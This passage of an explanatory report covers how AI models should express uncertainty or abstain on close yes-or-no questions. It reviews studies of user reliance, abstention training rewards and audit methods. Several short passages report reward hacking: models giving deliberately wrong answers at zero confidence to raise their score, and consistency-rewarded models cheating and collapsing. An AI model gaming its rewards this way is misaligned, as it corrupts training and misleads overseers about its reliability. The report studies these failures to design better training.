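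The wording can matter much more when people have to decide whether to rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and those that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. But they relied on answers with "most likely" 84% of the time, as often as on those that began "I am sure it's". An assistant that says "most likely safe" after a 14–6 vote could therefore sound nearly certain.

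People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though percentages look more precise. Among the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the reply that was accurate or that came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. In the experiment, initial trust was also lower with percentages than with any other format.

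Hedges help most when they appear on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of placing them. When researchers who knew the truth put hedges only on the system's errors, people accepted 34% of those errors instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct contributions barely changed. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, it flagged 29 errors but also 13 correct contributions. Acceptance of the flagged errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of correct contributions fell by a similar amount, and neither change was statistically significant. A gate's hedges are more like the system's than the researchers', because they are also placed without knowledge of which verdicts are wrong.

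Even when hedges were perfectly placed, people still accepted a third of the errors. That matters when one error is very harmful. In the ibuprofen example with a 9–1 vote, a user who follows a hedged "yes" faces an average loss of 10, while one who asks a pharmacist instead faces a loss of 2. If a third of users follow the "yes" and the rest ask a pharmacist, the average is about 4.7, more than twice the loss from abstaining. But abstaining keeps the loss at 2 only if users then ask a pharmacist. Those who take the tablet without asking face the same average loss of 10 as those who follow a "yes". With these losses, hedging is better than abstaining only if it leads fewer people to take the tablet unchecked.

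Where a hedge appears in a reply also matters. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at spotting errors. Marking the uncertainty of the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers, which is closer to what a warning should do. Marking uncertainty on the relations between claims led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, as if they took the markings as a substitute for checking.

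Explaining an assistant's uncertainty may have little effect on how confident users are in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident whether the system explained its uncertainty, explained its verdict or gave no explanation. They were slightly more confident when the system was more certain.

People seldom doubt an AI's answer when it comes without a hedge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also get advice from an AI that the researchers had set up to be nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it. In another, access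 to the AI raised people's average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 and cut the share of questions they got right from 28% to 10%.

Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only a little. In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, they declined to answer 41% of questions without the AI and 8% with it. These experiments compared AI advice with no advice, so they don't measure the effect of hedging. But they make it hard to argue that an assistant can safely give bare yes-or-no answers because users will judge for themselves.

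### Showing people the conflicting answers

An assistant could show users several of its answers instead of telling them that the answers disagree. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers together, and another ten with their similarities highlighted. They found no statistically significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily miss a real one. In interviews, some participants said they had compared the answers and treated agreement as a sign of reliability. One of them took differences between the answers as evidence that the model knew a lot.

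One question was a puzzle about who has an elder brother, and the correct answer was Clarissa. In one set of ten answers that participants saw, eight first named Keira, though two of those eight later concluded it was Clarissa. Someone who skimmed the openings and went with the majority would have got it wrong. Showing users the raw samples can therefore leave them relying on the same unreliable vote as the gate, with much more to read.

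Visible contradictions make people more careful in some settings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and found three features likely to affect how much they relied on it: inconsistencies, explanations and sources. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), people relied less on inconsistent responses than on consistent ones, but still relied on the inconsistent ones about 62% of the time. The figure was 57% among those who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines.

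A short summary of the disagreement is probably more useful than ten full replies. It can include the best argument for "yes", the best argument for "no", and the fact that would decide between them.

### Five replies to one question

Suppose 14 of 20 samples say that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril and 6 say that it isn't. The assistant could send any of these replies:

| Type of reply | Example |
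|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with lisinopril." |
| Verdict with odds | "Probably yes, but 6 of the 20 answers I generated said no." |
| Both arguments and the deciding fact | "A normal dose for a day or two is fine for most people, but ibuprofen can strain the kidneys. It depends mainly on whether yours are healthy." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you have any kidney problems, and how long would you take it for?" |
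| Referral | "I get conflicting answers to this, so please ask a pharmacist before you take it." |

The bare verdict is the worst of these options. If the vote share is calibrated, the verdict's average loss is 30, and the user has no reason to check it. Stating the odds is honest, but a reader may take "6 of 20" for the proportion of people harmed, and the reply doesn't help them work out whether they are at risk.

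Giving both arguments is more helpful, because the user may know the deciding fact that the assistant lacks. The software can look for candidates in the samples it has already drawn, such as details that appear only in the six "no" replies. If the model wrote each verdict before its explanation, such a detail may not have produced the verdict, but it can still be medically relevant. This kind of reply works less well for someone who doesn't know how healthy their kidneys are. It also suits a lawyer with a question like the split appeals, where no missing fact would settle the matter and the lawyer needs the arguments.

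A clarifying question is worth asking if the answer could move the case out of the band where abstaining is best. Suppose 90% of the people who ask have healthy kidneys, and the combination is safe for them with probability 0.99. For the other 10%, it is safe with probability 0.10. Without asking, *s* is about 0.90, so the assistant should abstain, for a loss of 2. If it asks, it can say "yes" to the first group for an average loss of 1 and "no" to the second for 0.5, or 0.95 overall. Asking is therefore better if the burden of the question adds a loss of less than about 1. The assistant should resample after the user replies, since the new fact changes the yes-share.

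Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made its recommendation. Two-thirds of the recommendations broke one of the stated requirements, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, while the other participants accepted 39%. Those who had answered questions also spent an average of 55 seconds reading a response, compared with 81 seconds for the other participants.

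Part of this difference could be reasonable, because the questions let the assistant tailor its recommendations, and people accepted more of the correct ones too. But people who had answered questions were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it didn't (43%). Someone who has told an assistant about their kidneys might similarly assume it has dealt with every risk to their kidneys. The questions people answered were about tastes, not medical facts, so the effect might differ for a question about ibuprofen.

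Referral is the safest reply when the user can easily reach someone who knows. A user at a pharmacy counter can easily ask the pharmacist, but for someone who needs an answer late at night or can't afford a lawyer, a referral may amount to no answer at all. A referral is much more useful if it tells the user what to ask.

The assistant would probably serve the person with the headache best by first asking about kidney problems. If its sampled answers still disagree after the person replies, it can give both arguments and suggest asking a pharmacist.

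### When waiting does harm

Abstaining is worthwhile only if its penalty is low enough. If the two possible errors carry penalties of 100 and 5, the range in which abstaining is best narrows as the penalty for abstaining rises, and disappears when that penalty reaches 100 × 5/(100 + 5), or about 4.8. Above that, the assistant should always answer yes or no, however evenly the samples split.

Emergencies are the clearest case. Suppose someone who takes lisinopril writes that their tongue is swelling and asks whether to call an ambulance. A wrong "no" might do 100 units of harm, an unnecessary call 5, and abstaining 50 if the person then waits to see what happens. "Yes" is then the best answer whenever the chance that they need an ambulance is above 5/105, or about 5%. Even if 18 of 20 sampled answers were "no", and that vote were calibrated, the chance would be 10%, so the assistant should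 tell them to call.

Until the answer arrives, a delay has the same effect as abstaining. A service should therefore check for signs of an emergency before it starts sampling answers, and send urgent advice immediately if it finds any. Clarifying questions can wait until the person has called for help. Conditional advice is also risky in an emergency, because the person may not be able to check the condition. For example, someone without a meter can't tell whether their glucose is above the level at which they were told to go to hospital.

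Many serious questions aren't urgent, though, and a serious tone doesn't justify dropping hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Jackson and colleagues that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is more severe or the user sounds anxious. Someone deciding next week whether to have an operation has time to hear that the answer is a close call, and has more reason than most people to want to know.

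## Can a model be trained to hold back without resampling?

A disagreement gate may have to generate 20 replies before it sends one. The assistant would need much less compute if the model itself held back, in a single reply, on the questions where its answers would have split. The usual training methods don't produce this behaviour, and some make it rarer.

### Why guessing pays

Companies train models to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The model generates several replies to a question with a known answer, and the training software scores each one and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In the simplest scheme, a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, guessing at random then scores 0.5 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

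The scoring also treats an abstention the same as a mistake. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a common training method called GRPO, which compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same question. Suppose one reply in a group of two is false and the other is "I don't know". If both score −1, neither is better than average, so training doesn't make the honest reply more likely. When *TruthRL* scored replies this way, abstention quickly fell almost to zero.

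*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how well finished models hold back. Its 20 sets of questions include more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. One asks how much of a steroid to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The paper compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. Correct abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had covered.

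They also followed one open model through its stages of training. Training on example replies and on human preferences mostly made it better at abstaining, though not on questions with missing context. The final stage, which rewarded right answers, made it worse at abstaining. Giving a reasoning model more room to think raised its accuracy but did not help it abstain. Its reasoning often expressed doubt, yet the final reply still gave a definite answer.

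*AbstentionBench* mostly tests models on questions that have no answer or lack a necessary fact. A model could learn to ask for the dog's weight and still answer "yes" or "no" at random about ibuprofen. The models tested are also old, including GPT-4o and o1.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't seem to be enough to make it hold back. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models that they could abstain and that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong scores −910, while one that always says "I don't know" scores 0.

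These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some newer models abstain when the prompt offers the option, but the tests by Ling and colleagues suggest that they do so without weighing the risk of an error. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Three rewards instead of two

Mohamadi and colleagues change the scoring during training. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ is a penalty chosen by the developer. If the model's answer is right with probability *c*, answering earns on average

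*c* − λ(1 − *c*)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if this is positive, which means

*c* > λ/(1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule in another form. A wrong answer scores 1 + λ points less than a right one, and an abstention scores 1 point less, so the ratio of these two losses sets the threshold.

| Penalty λ | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
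| 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

*TruthRL* uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. That works for open questions, where a model's best guess may have only a 20% chance of being right. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the expected reward never favours abstaining. If "yes" is right with probability 0.55, saying it earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, which is more than the 0 for abstaining. With a penalty of 10, the same "yes" earns 0.55 − 4.5 = −3.95 on average, so abstaining is better.

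Under a penalty of 1, a model that leans towards the wrong answer could still improve its score by abstaining, but it would improve it more by switching to the other answer. Once it has learned to give the better answer, abstaining no longer improves its score.

One penalty may not be enough for a single question, either. With the invented losses from the earlier ibuprofen example, a "yes" should require a probability above 0.98 and a "no" a probability above 0.60, which correspond to penalties of 49 for a wrong "yes" and 1.5 for a wrong "no". A developer who used 49 for both errors would train the model to withhold many useful warnings.

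### What the training does

On open questions, even a penalty of 1 makes a large difference. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and tested it on four sets of factual questions, with documents to consult. The table shows the averages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Examples of right answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
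| +1 for right, −1 for anything else | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| +1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model trained with three rewards gave about 8 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the model trained with two, but also about 29 fewer wrong ones. It was also right more often than the original model, so it had not simply learned to answer less often.

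Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty when training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model had to work out who was which. With no penalty, it almost never abstained and was right on 84% of the puzzles. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on 19.5% and was right on 77.5%. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of the answers it gave were right, but it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and more than 95% of the hard ones.

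They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult problems from school mathematics competitions. The last two columns of the table show each model's results with a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 10.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Score per 100 questions, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 81 | 25 |
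| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 60 | 35 |

The first step, to a penalty of 1, was a good trade because the model gave up one right answer for every five errors it avoided. When the penalty rose from 1 to 10, the model gave up about 25 more right answers to avoid three or four more errors. That is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful, and a yes-or-no question needs the higher penalty.

In medicine too, a model trained to abstain can lose many right answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a penalty of 1 for errors and a reward of 0.3 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when confidence is above 0.65. Wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%, so the model lost almost one right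 answer for each error it avoided. The test set had only about 100 questions.

### When the model stops answering

Granite-3.3-2B, a smaller model in that study, learned from the same rewards to say "I don't know" to every question. The same thing happened on the islander puzzles at a penalty of 20.

Average accuracy explains much of this. Early in training, a model hasn't learned which questions it can handle, so it can do little better than answer every question or abstain on every question. Granite started out right on 46.8% of the questions and wrong on 53.2%, so answering everything gave an average reward of −0.06, compared with 0.3 for abstaining. Qwen averaged 0.35 by answering everything, just above the reward for abstaining, and it kept answering most questions.

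A model can recover from abstaining too often. On the islander puzzles with a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy ones rose to 97% around step 80 of training and fell back to 10% by step 300. But recovery isn't guaranteed, because a model that nearly always abstains produces few answers for training to reward. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that under the usual training methods, the push away from constant abstention shrinks towards zero as abstention approaches 100%.

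Their remedy is to reward logarithms of probabilities. They put the rewards on a different scale, with 1 for a right answer, *k* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. (Adding λ to each of the earlier rewards and dividing by 1 + λ gives the same scale, with *k* = λ/(1 + λ), so *k* is the confidence threshold.) For each question, training then tries to maximise

(1 − *k*) log P(right) + *k* log(1 − P(wrong))

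If the model almost always abstains, P(right) is close to zero and its logarithm is a large negative number, so training still pushes the model strongly to start answering again.

On AIME, a mathematics competition, this training reduced the error rate of a model with 4 billion parameters from 79.1% to 8.9% with *k* at 0.8, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Arora and colleagues trained the model at five levels of *k*, each with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for 0.8, so it could be more or less cautious on request. Mohamadi and colleagues had less success when they put the penalty in the prompt during training. Their model's abstention rate varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points among models trained separately for each penalty.

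The skill also carried over to other subjects. On *AbstentionBench*, the model's abstention score, which accounts for both missed and needless abstentions, was 0.677 at the most cautious level reported and 0.472 at *k* = 0.2. A standard assistant of the same size scored 0.590.

On close questions, though, the logarithms reward a model for answering in some runs and not in others. Suppose a model is right half the time when it answers a yes-or-no question, and let *a* be the share of runs in which it answers. Then P(right) and P(wrong) are both *a*/2, and with *k* at 0.8 the formula is highest when *a* is 0.4. An ideally trained model would therefore say "yes" in 20% of runs, "no" in 20% and "I don't know" in 60%, whereas with the plain three-way reward it would always say "I don't know".

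### Trained abstention can reverse too

The decoder draws "I don't know" at random, like any other reply. Mohamadi and colleagues took the islander model trained with a penalty of 1 and, whenever it abstained, asked it again, up to 64 times, until it answered. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

The paper presents this as a useful technique, and it is for puzzles, where about four in five of the extra answers were right. But about 96% of the model's first-attempt answers were right, so an initial "I don't know" was a warning that later answers were less reliable. A user who keeps pressing "regenerate" on the ibuprofen question until the assistant commits to an answer ignores that warning.

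An abstention, like a "yes", can therefore change if the model is asked again. If a model says "I don't know" in 60% of runs, four users in ten will still get a verdict, without knowing that most users didn't. A gate that resamples the model can count abstentions as votes for neither verdict and withhold the answer from everyone. So the training makes the gate's votes more informative, but it doesn't replace the gate on close questions.

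### Rewarding an honest number

A developer who doesn't know the stakes in advance could train the model to state a probability, and then choose the threshold later. In one scheme, which Arora and colleagues used for comparison, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. Its reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability *c*, the average reward is highest when *q* = *c*, so the scheme encourages the model to state its confidence accurately.

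The point for being right is essential. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that without it, a model can score higher by being wrong on purpose. An honest model then scores −*c*(1 − *c*) on average, which is about −0.25 when *c* is 0.55. If it instead gives an answer that is sure to be wrong, such as nonsense, and states a confidence of 0, it scores 0. With the extra point, the honest model scores *c*², or about 0.30, and the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0. Tan and colleagues observed this kind of cheating in training on practical sets of questions, and found that rewards designed to rule it out resisted it.

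Stated confidence suits yes-or-no questions because the user can see from "55%" that the question is close, and the developer doesn't have to choose λ. Both Arora's and Mohamadi's teams report that models trained directly to abstain made better trade-offs than models with a threshold on their stated confidence. But each team was comparing the threshold approach with its own method, and neither team's main test used yes-or-no questions.

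### Training on the model's own agreement

All of these rewards require a known right answer. Nobody can supply one for the appeals that split the judges, but a developer can still measure how often the model gives each verdict and train it to be open about that. The usual procedure is to sample several replies to each question, group those that mean the same thing, and use each group's share of the replies as the target. The model then learns to abstain or hedge in line with those shares.

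In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) had the model end each reply with "sure" or "unsure" and counted "unsure" as an abstention. During training, the model answered each question ten times. A reply earned the confidence reward if it ended with "sure" and at least five of the ten replies gave the same answer, or if it ended with "unsure" and fewer than five did.

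The trained model's score, out of 100, combines whether it still answered questions the original model got right and whether it abstained on those the original got wrong. The model was trained on one set of factual questions, and the gain came mainly on others. On a trivia test, Llama 3 8B scored 70.8, against 65.0 for a similar method that used one uncertainty score per question and 49.5 for one that taught the model to abstain on questions it had got wrong. On the kind of questions used in training, the older method scored higher, at 79.0 to 74.3.

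On a yes-or-no question, this reward has the same flaw as a penalty of 1. At least five of any ten verdicts match the majority, so a majority verdict always earns the reward for "sure". If the split is 6–4, the reward favors "sure" in the six "yes" replies and "unsure" in the four "no" replies. If it is 5–5, the reward favors "sure" in all ten. A developer who wanted the model to say "unsure" when its verdicts are closely split would have to raise the threshold to perhaps nine in ten.

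Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained a model to use graded hedges instead of a single cut-off. They sampled ten replies to each of 5,654 trivia questions. For each reply, they calculated the share of the other replies that did not contradict it, then had another model add a matching phrase. The phrase was "certain" for a share above 0.9, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, and "unlikely" for 0.2 to 0.3. They then trained the original model on the rewritten replies.

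Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. The original score was little better than the model would get by always sounding certain, and asking it to express uncertainty had raised the score only to 0.58. The improvement was almost as large on two sets of questions the model had not trained on. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Preparing the examples took 15 hours and training about 2.5 hours on a single chip, which is very little by industry standards.

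The trained model's hedges can sound odd. When asked who directed a certain film, it replied that the director was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. But the same habit would be useful on a yes-or-no question. Suppose the model says ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril in 70% of runs and unsafe in the rest. A user who drew a "yes" would read that the combination is likely to be safe, and a user who drew a "no" would read that it is unlikely to be unsafe, which means nearly the same thing. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual questions, so nobody knows yet whether this works for medical or legal advice.

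This kind of training can't help with self-consistent errors, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer would learn to mark that answer as certain.

### Labels that go out of date

The labels describe the model only as it was when the developer sampled it. If the ibuprofen question had a yes-share of 0.70 then, the model learns to answer "likely". A later round of training might move the yes-share to 0.95 or 0.40, and the model could still answer "likely". Claude Haiku 5.5 was much less consistent than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Suzuki's tests, so hedges that suited one version could badly mislead users of the next.

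The same problem affects methods that label questions by whether the model can answer them. To build one such training set, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 replies to each question and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if none was right. They note that these sets are specific to one model and can make it too cautious. Training can also make a label wrong if the model learns the answer to a question it was supposed to decline.

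Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem. An and Xu's reward counts agreement among fresh replies at every step, so the targets change along with the model. But once training ends, nothing adjusts the model's wording to match the votes, and the developer has to measure the match again after each update.

### Can a model know its vote share without sampling?

If a model could report how its answers would split, there would be no need to take 20 samples. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this when asked. The goal was replies such as "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille", with proportions that matched how often the model actually gave each answer.

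To score a reply, the researchers drew 50 answers to the question from the model, then drew more and hid one word at a time in the new ones. A second model predicted each hidden word twice, once given the 50 answers and once given only the summary. If the summary contained the same information as the 50 answers, the two sets of predictions should be similar. The score measures the difference between them, so lower is better.

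| Model | One plain answer | Reasoning about the options, then one summary | Sampling ten answers, then summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 97 |
| QwQ 32B (a reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 91 |

Asking these models to describe their own uncertainty gave a less accurate picture than a plain answer that mentioned no uncertainty. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summary offered several possibilities even though its actual answers all agreed. Summaries based on ten real samples were better for nearly every model tested, but took about 3.7 seconds to produce instead of 1.6.

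These models had no training for the task, and later work by Eikema and colleagues suggests that training makes a difference. Besides the hedging models, they trained a version of OLMo2 13B to predict from its activations what share of its other answers would agree with a given one. It reached a faithfulness score of 0.81, slightly better than the hedging models. This fits the finding that probes could detect a model's verdict before it had written any reasoning. After a single pass, the activations contain at least some information about how the model will answer, even if the model can't state it when asked.

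The predictor was weakest at identifying questions with high agreement, which are the ones a gate should let through. It never predicted agreement above 80% on the 932 test questions, although it should have for some. A gate requiring 90% agreement would have withheld every answer using these predictions. The questions were about obscure facts on which the model usually gave inconsistent answers, so a predictor trained on easier questions might do better.

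For now, the sensible use of such a predictor is to decide which questions to resample. Once the service had checked that predictions of very high agreement were reliable, it could answer questions with such predictions straight away and draw the full 20 samples for the rest.

### Rewarding agreement itself

One shortcut is to reward the model for consistency. The software samples a group of replies, finds the most common answer and rewards every reply that gives it. This makes the model's verdicts steadier, which seems to be the goal, and no one has to know the right answer.

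This can improve a model that is usually right. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), Zhang, Yao and colleagues used a more refined version of the idea, rewarding replies whose reasoning pointed steadily towards their final answer. A small Llama model trained this way without known answers scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% when it was trained with them.

But the model can also earn the reward without solving anything. Zhang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem, which would always agree with itself and so earn the full reward under majority voting. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which long training on such rewards ended in cheating and a collapse in performance. In the paper's own experiments, these rewards helped models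 that had already seen plenty of similar material, such as Qwen models in mathematics, and failed with Llama models.

On a yes-or-no question, the model can collapse without any trick. Suppose it says "yes" to the ibuprofen question 60% of the time, and the software rewards each reply that matches the majority of 101 replies. The majority is almost always "yes", so training pushes the share of "yes" replies from 60% towards 100%, whatever the truth is. Before training, a gate that drew 20 samples would typically have got a 12–8 split and withheld the answer. After training, it gets 20–0 and sends a plain "yes". The model has learned nothing about the two medicines, and if the right answer is "no", it now gives the wrong answer consistently instead of 60% of the time.

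An and Xu guard against this by adding a separate reward for correct answers. That reward stops the model from settling on the same wrong answer every time when the right one is known, but it doesn't preserve the split between yes and no on close questions. Always giving the likelier answer produces fewer errors than sampling, so rewarding accuracy also pushes the model to commit to one answer. Every three-way reward with a penalty of 1 or less does the same.

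Wei and colleagues found a similar effect on open-ended questions. Before training, taking a majority vote over more replies made Llama 3.1 8B more accurate and led it to abstain more often. After ordinary training for accuracy, the model almost never abstained, and voting did little to reduce its errors. A developer who trains for stability, deliberately or not, can thus remove the signal that a gate uses.

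The safest approach is probably to change what the model says about its answers without changing the answers themselves. Eikema and colleagues compared the mix of answers before and after this kind of training and found that it changed only slightly. The mix changed less with their simplest kind of hedge, a phrase added at the end of the reply, than when they just asked the original model to express uncertainty. A developer can still resample a model trained this way and check whether the hedge in each reply matches the votes.

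## How can an outsider check that the behaviour is real?

If a company says its assistant now abstains when its answers would conflict, outsiders can't inspect the company's samples or training, but they can ask the assistant the same question many times and count the replies. The main difficulty is that abstaining also hides the conflicting answers that should have caused it.

### An audit that only asks questions

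The auditor starts with a fixed set of yes-or-no questions where a wrong answer would do harm. Most should have known answers, such as whether a medicine's official label warns against a certain combination. The rest should be questions that divide experts, such as how to decide an appeal in which one judge dissented. The auditor should keep some questions secret, because a company could tune its product to a published list.

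The auditor should ask each question in the product that the public uses, in a new conversation, with memory and personalisation switched off. Testing the underlying model through a developer's service instead could miss a disagreement gate, which may exist only in the product. The auditor should also finish each round quickly and record the dates, since the company can change the system at any time.

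The auditor asks each question in two forms, 20 times each. The ordinary form is what a user would type, and the answers show how often the assistant gives a verdict, hedges or abstains. The best-guess form adds a request to end with "yes" or "no" even if unsure. Its answers give an estimate of the yes-share, including on questions where the assistant normally abstains. With 300 questions, the audit takes 12,000 conversations.

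Asking for a best guess may change the verdict, as the lettered options did in the asthma case. If the ordinary replies contain enough verdicts, the auditor should check that the share of yes answers is similar with and without that request. If the product takes a hidden majority vote before replying, its answers to both versions of the question will look steadier than the model's individual answers are.

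### What to report

The auditor should publish the whole distribution of vote shares, because evenly split answers on a few questions can produce the same average as slight wavering on every question. The auditor calculates coverage and selective risk from the ordinary replies, using only the questions with known answers for selective risk.

The auditor can also use two other rates to check whether the assistant abstains on the right questions. The first is how often it gives a flat verdict on split questions, which the auditor might define as those where at least 5 of 20 best guesses differ from the majority. The second is how often it abstains on questions where at least 19 of the 20 best guesses are right.

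The table shows these measures for four imaginary assistants built on the same model. Out of 100 questions with known answers, the model is always right on 70, always wrong on 10 and evenly split between yes and no on 20. Half the questions in each group are medical and half are legal.

| Assistant's policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Flat verdicts on split questions | Abstentions on stable, correct questions |
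|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 100% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Never answers | 0% | None to measure | 0% | 100% |
| Abstains on every medical question | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Abstains on split questions | 80% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

An assistant that never answers gets a perfect score for flat verdicts, so the auditor has to report all four measures together. When the assistant that abstains on medical questions does answer, it is wrong as often as the one that always answers, though abstaining makes it look cautious.

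Adding questions usually improves these estimates more than repeating the same ones. Suppose an auditor asks 50 split questions 20 times each, and the assistant gives flat verdicts in 10% of the 1,000 replies. If the replies are independent, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. But if the assistant treats a given question the same way every time, the audit has only 50 independent observations, and the standard error is about 4 points.

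### Why "percent unstable" is hard to compare

Many studies count a question as unstable if any repeat gives a different answer, so the count depends heavily on how many times each question is asked. If an assistant gives the less common answer to a question 5% of the time, that question has a 64% chance of being flagged in 20 repeats, 40% in 10, 23% in 5 and 14% in 3.

In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 yes-or-no questions about ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border. They put 99 questions to each model in both English and Chinese, 396 probes in all, and ran each probe three times at temperature zero. The answers were unanimous on 83.6% of the probes and varied on the other 16.4%. That is much lower than GPT-4o's 43% on the split appeals, but the appeals study used 20 repeats, which gave each answer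 more chances to change.

Converting 16.4% into a figure for 20 repeats requires knowing how the dissent is distributed across probes. If all the dissent came from probes where yes and no were equally likely, 20 repeats would flag about 22% of all probes. If every probe had the same dissent rate, about 6%, 20 repeats would flag about 70%.

The chance that two runs disagree doesn't have this problem. The auditor can estimate it for each question as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. More runs make this estimate more precise but don't change its average. For the question with 5% dissent, the average is 0.095 with either five or 20 repeats. Audits still need similar questions and settings for their results to be comparable.

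### The cMFG score

Researchers often summarise faithful uncertainty with a score called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). They score how well the certainty of each reply's wording matches its agreement with resampled replies. They then sort the replies into ten bands of agreement, from 0–10% to 90–100%, average the scores within each band, and average the ten results. Because each band counts equally, a model that is nearly always consistent can't get a high score just by always sounding certain.

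A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its match in each band equals the level of agreement, which averages one half across the bands. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 more broadly, as the score of any strategy whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. The formula doesn't support that. If a model always speaks with decisiveness *d*, its score is

1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²)/2

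This is 0.5 when *d* is 1 but 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. An assistant that added "it could go either way" to every answer would therefore score higher than most of the models researchers have tested, but the caveat wouldn't help users tell which answers to trust.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) scored 16 models on ten sets of questions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) scored newer models and introduced a revised score, cMFG*. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

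| Models | cMFG | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models in 2025, with no request to hedge | 0.36–0.54 | – |
| The same models, with the best prompt for each set | 0.50–0.62 | – |
| GPT-5, asked to hedge | 0.51 | 0.61 |
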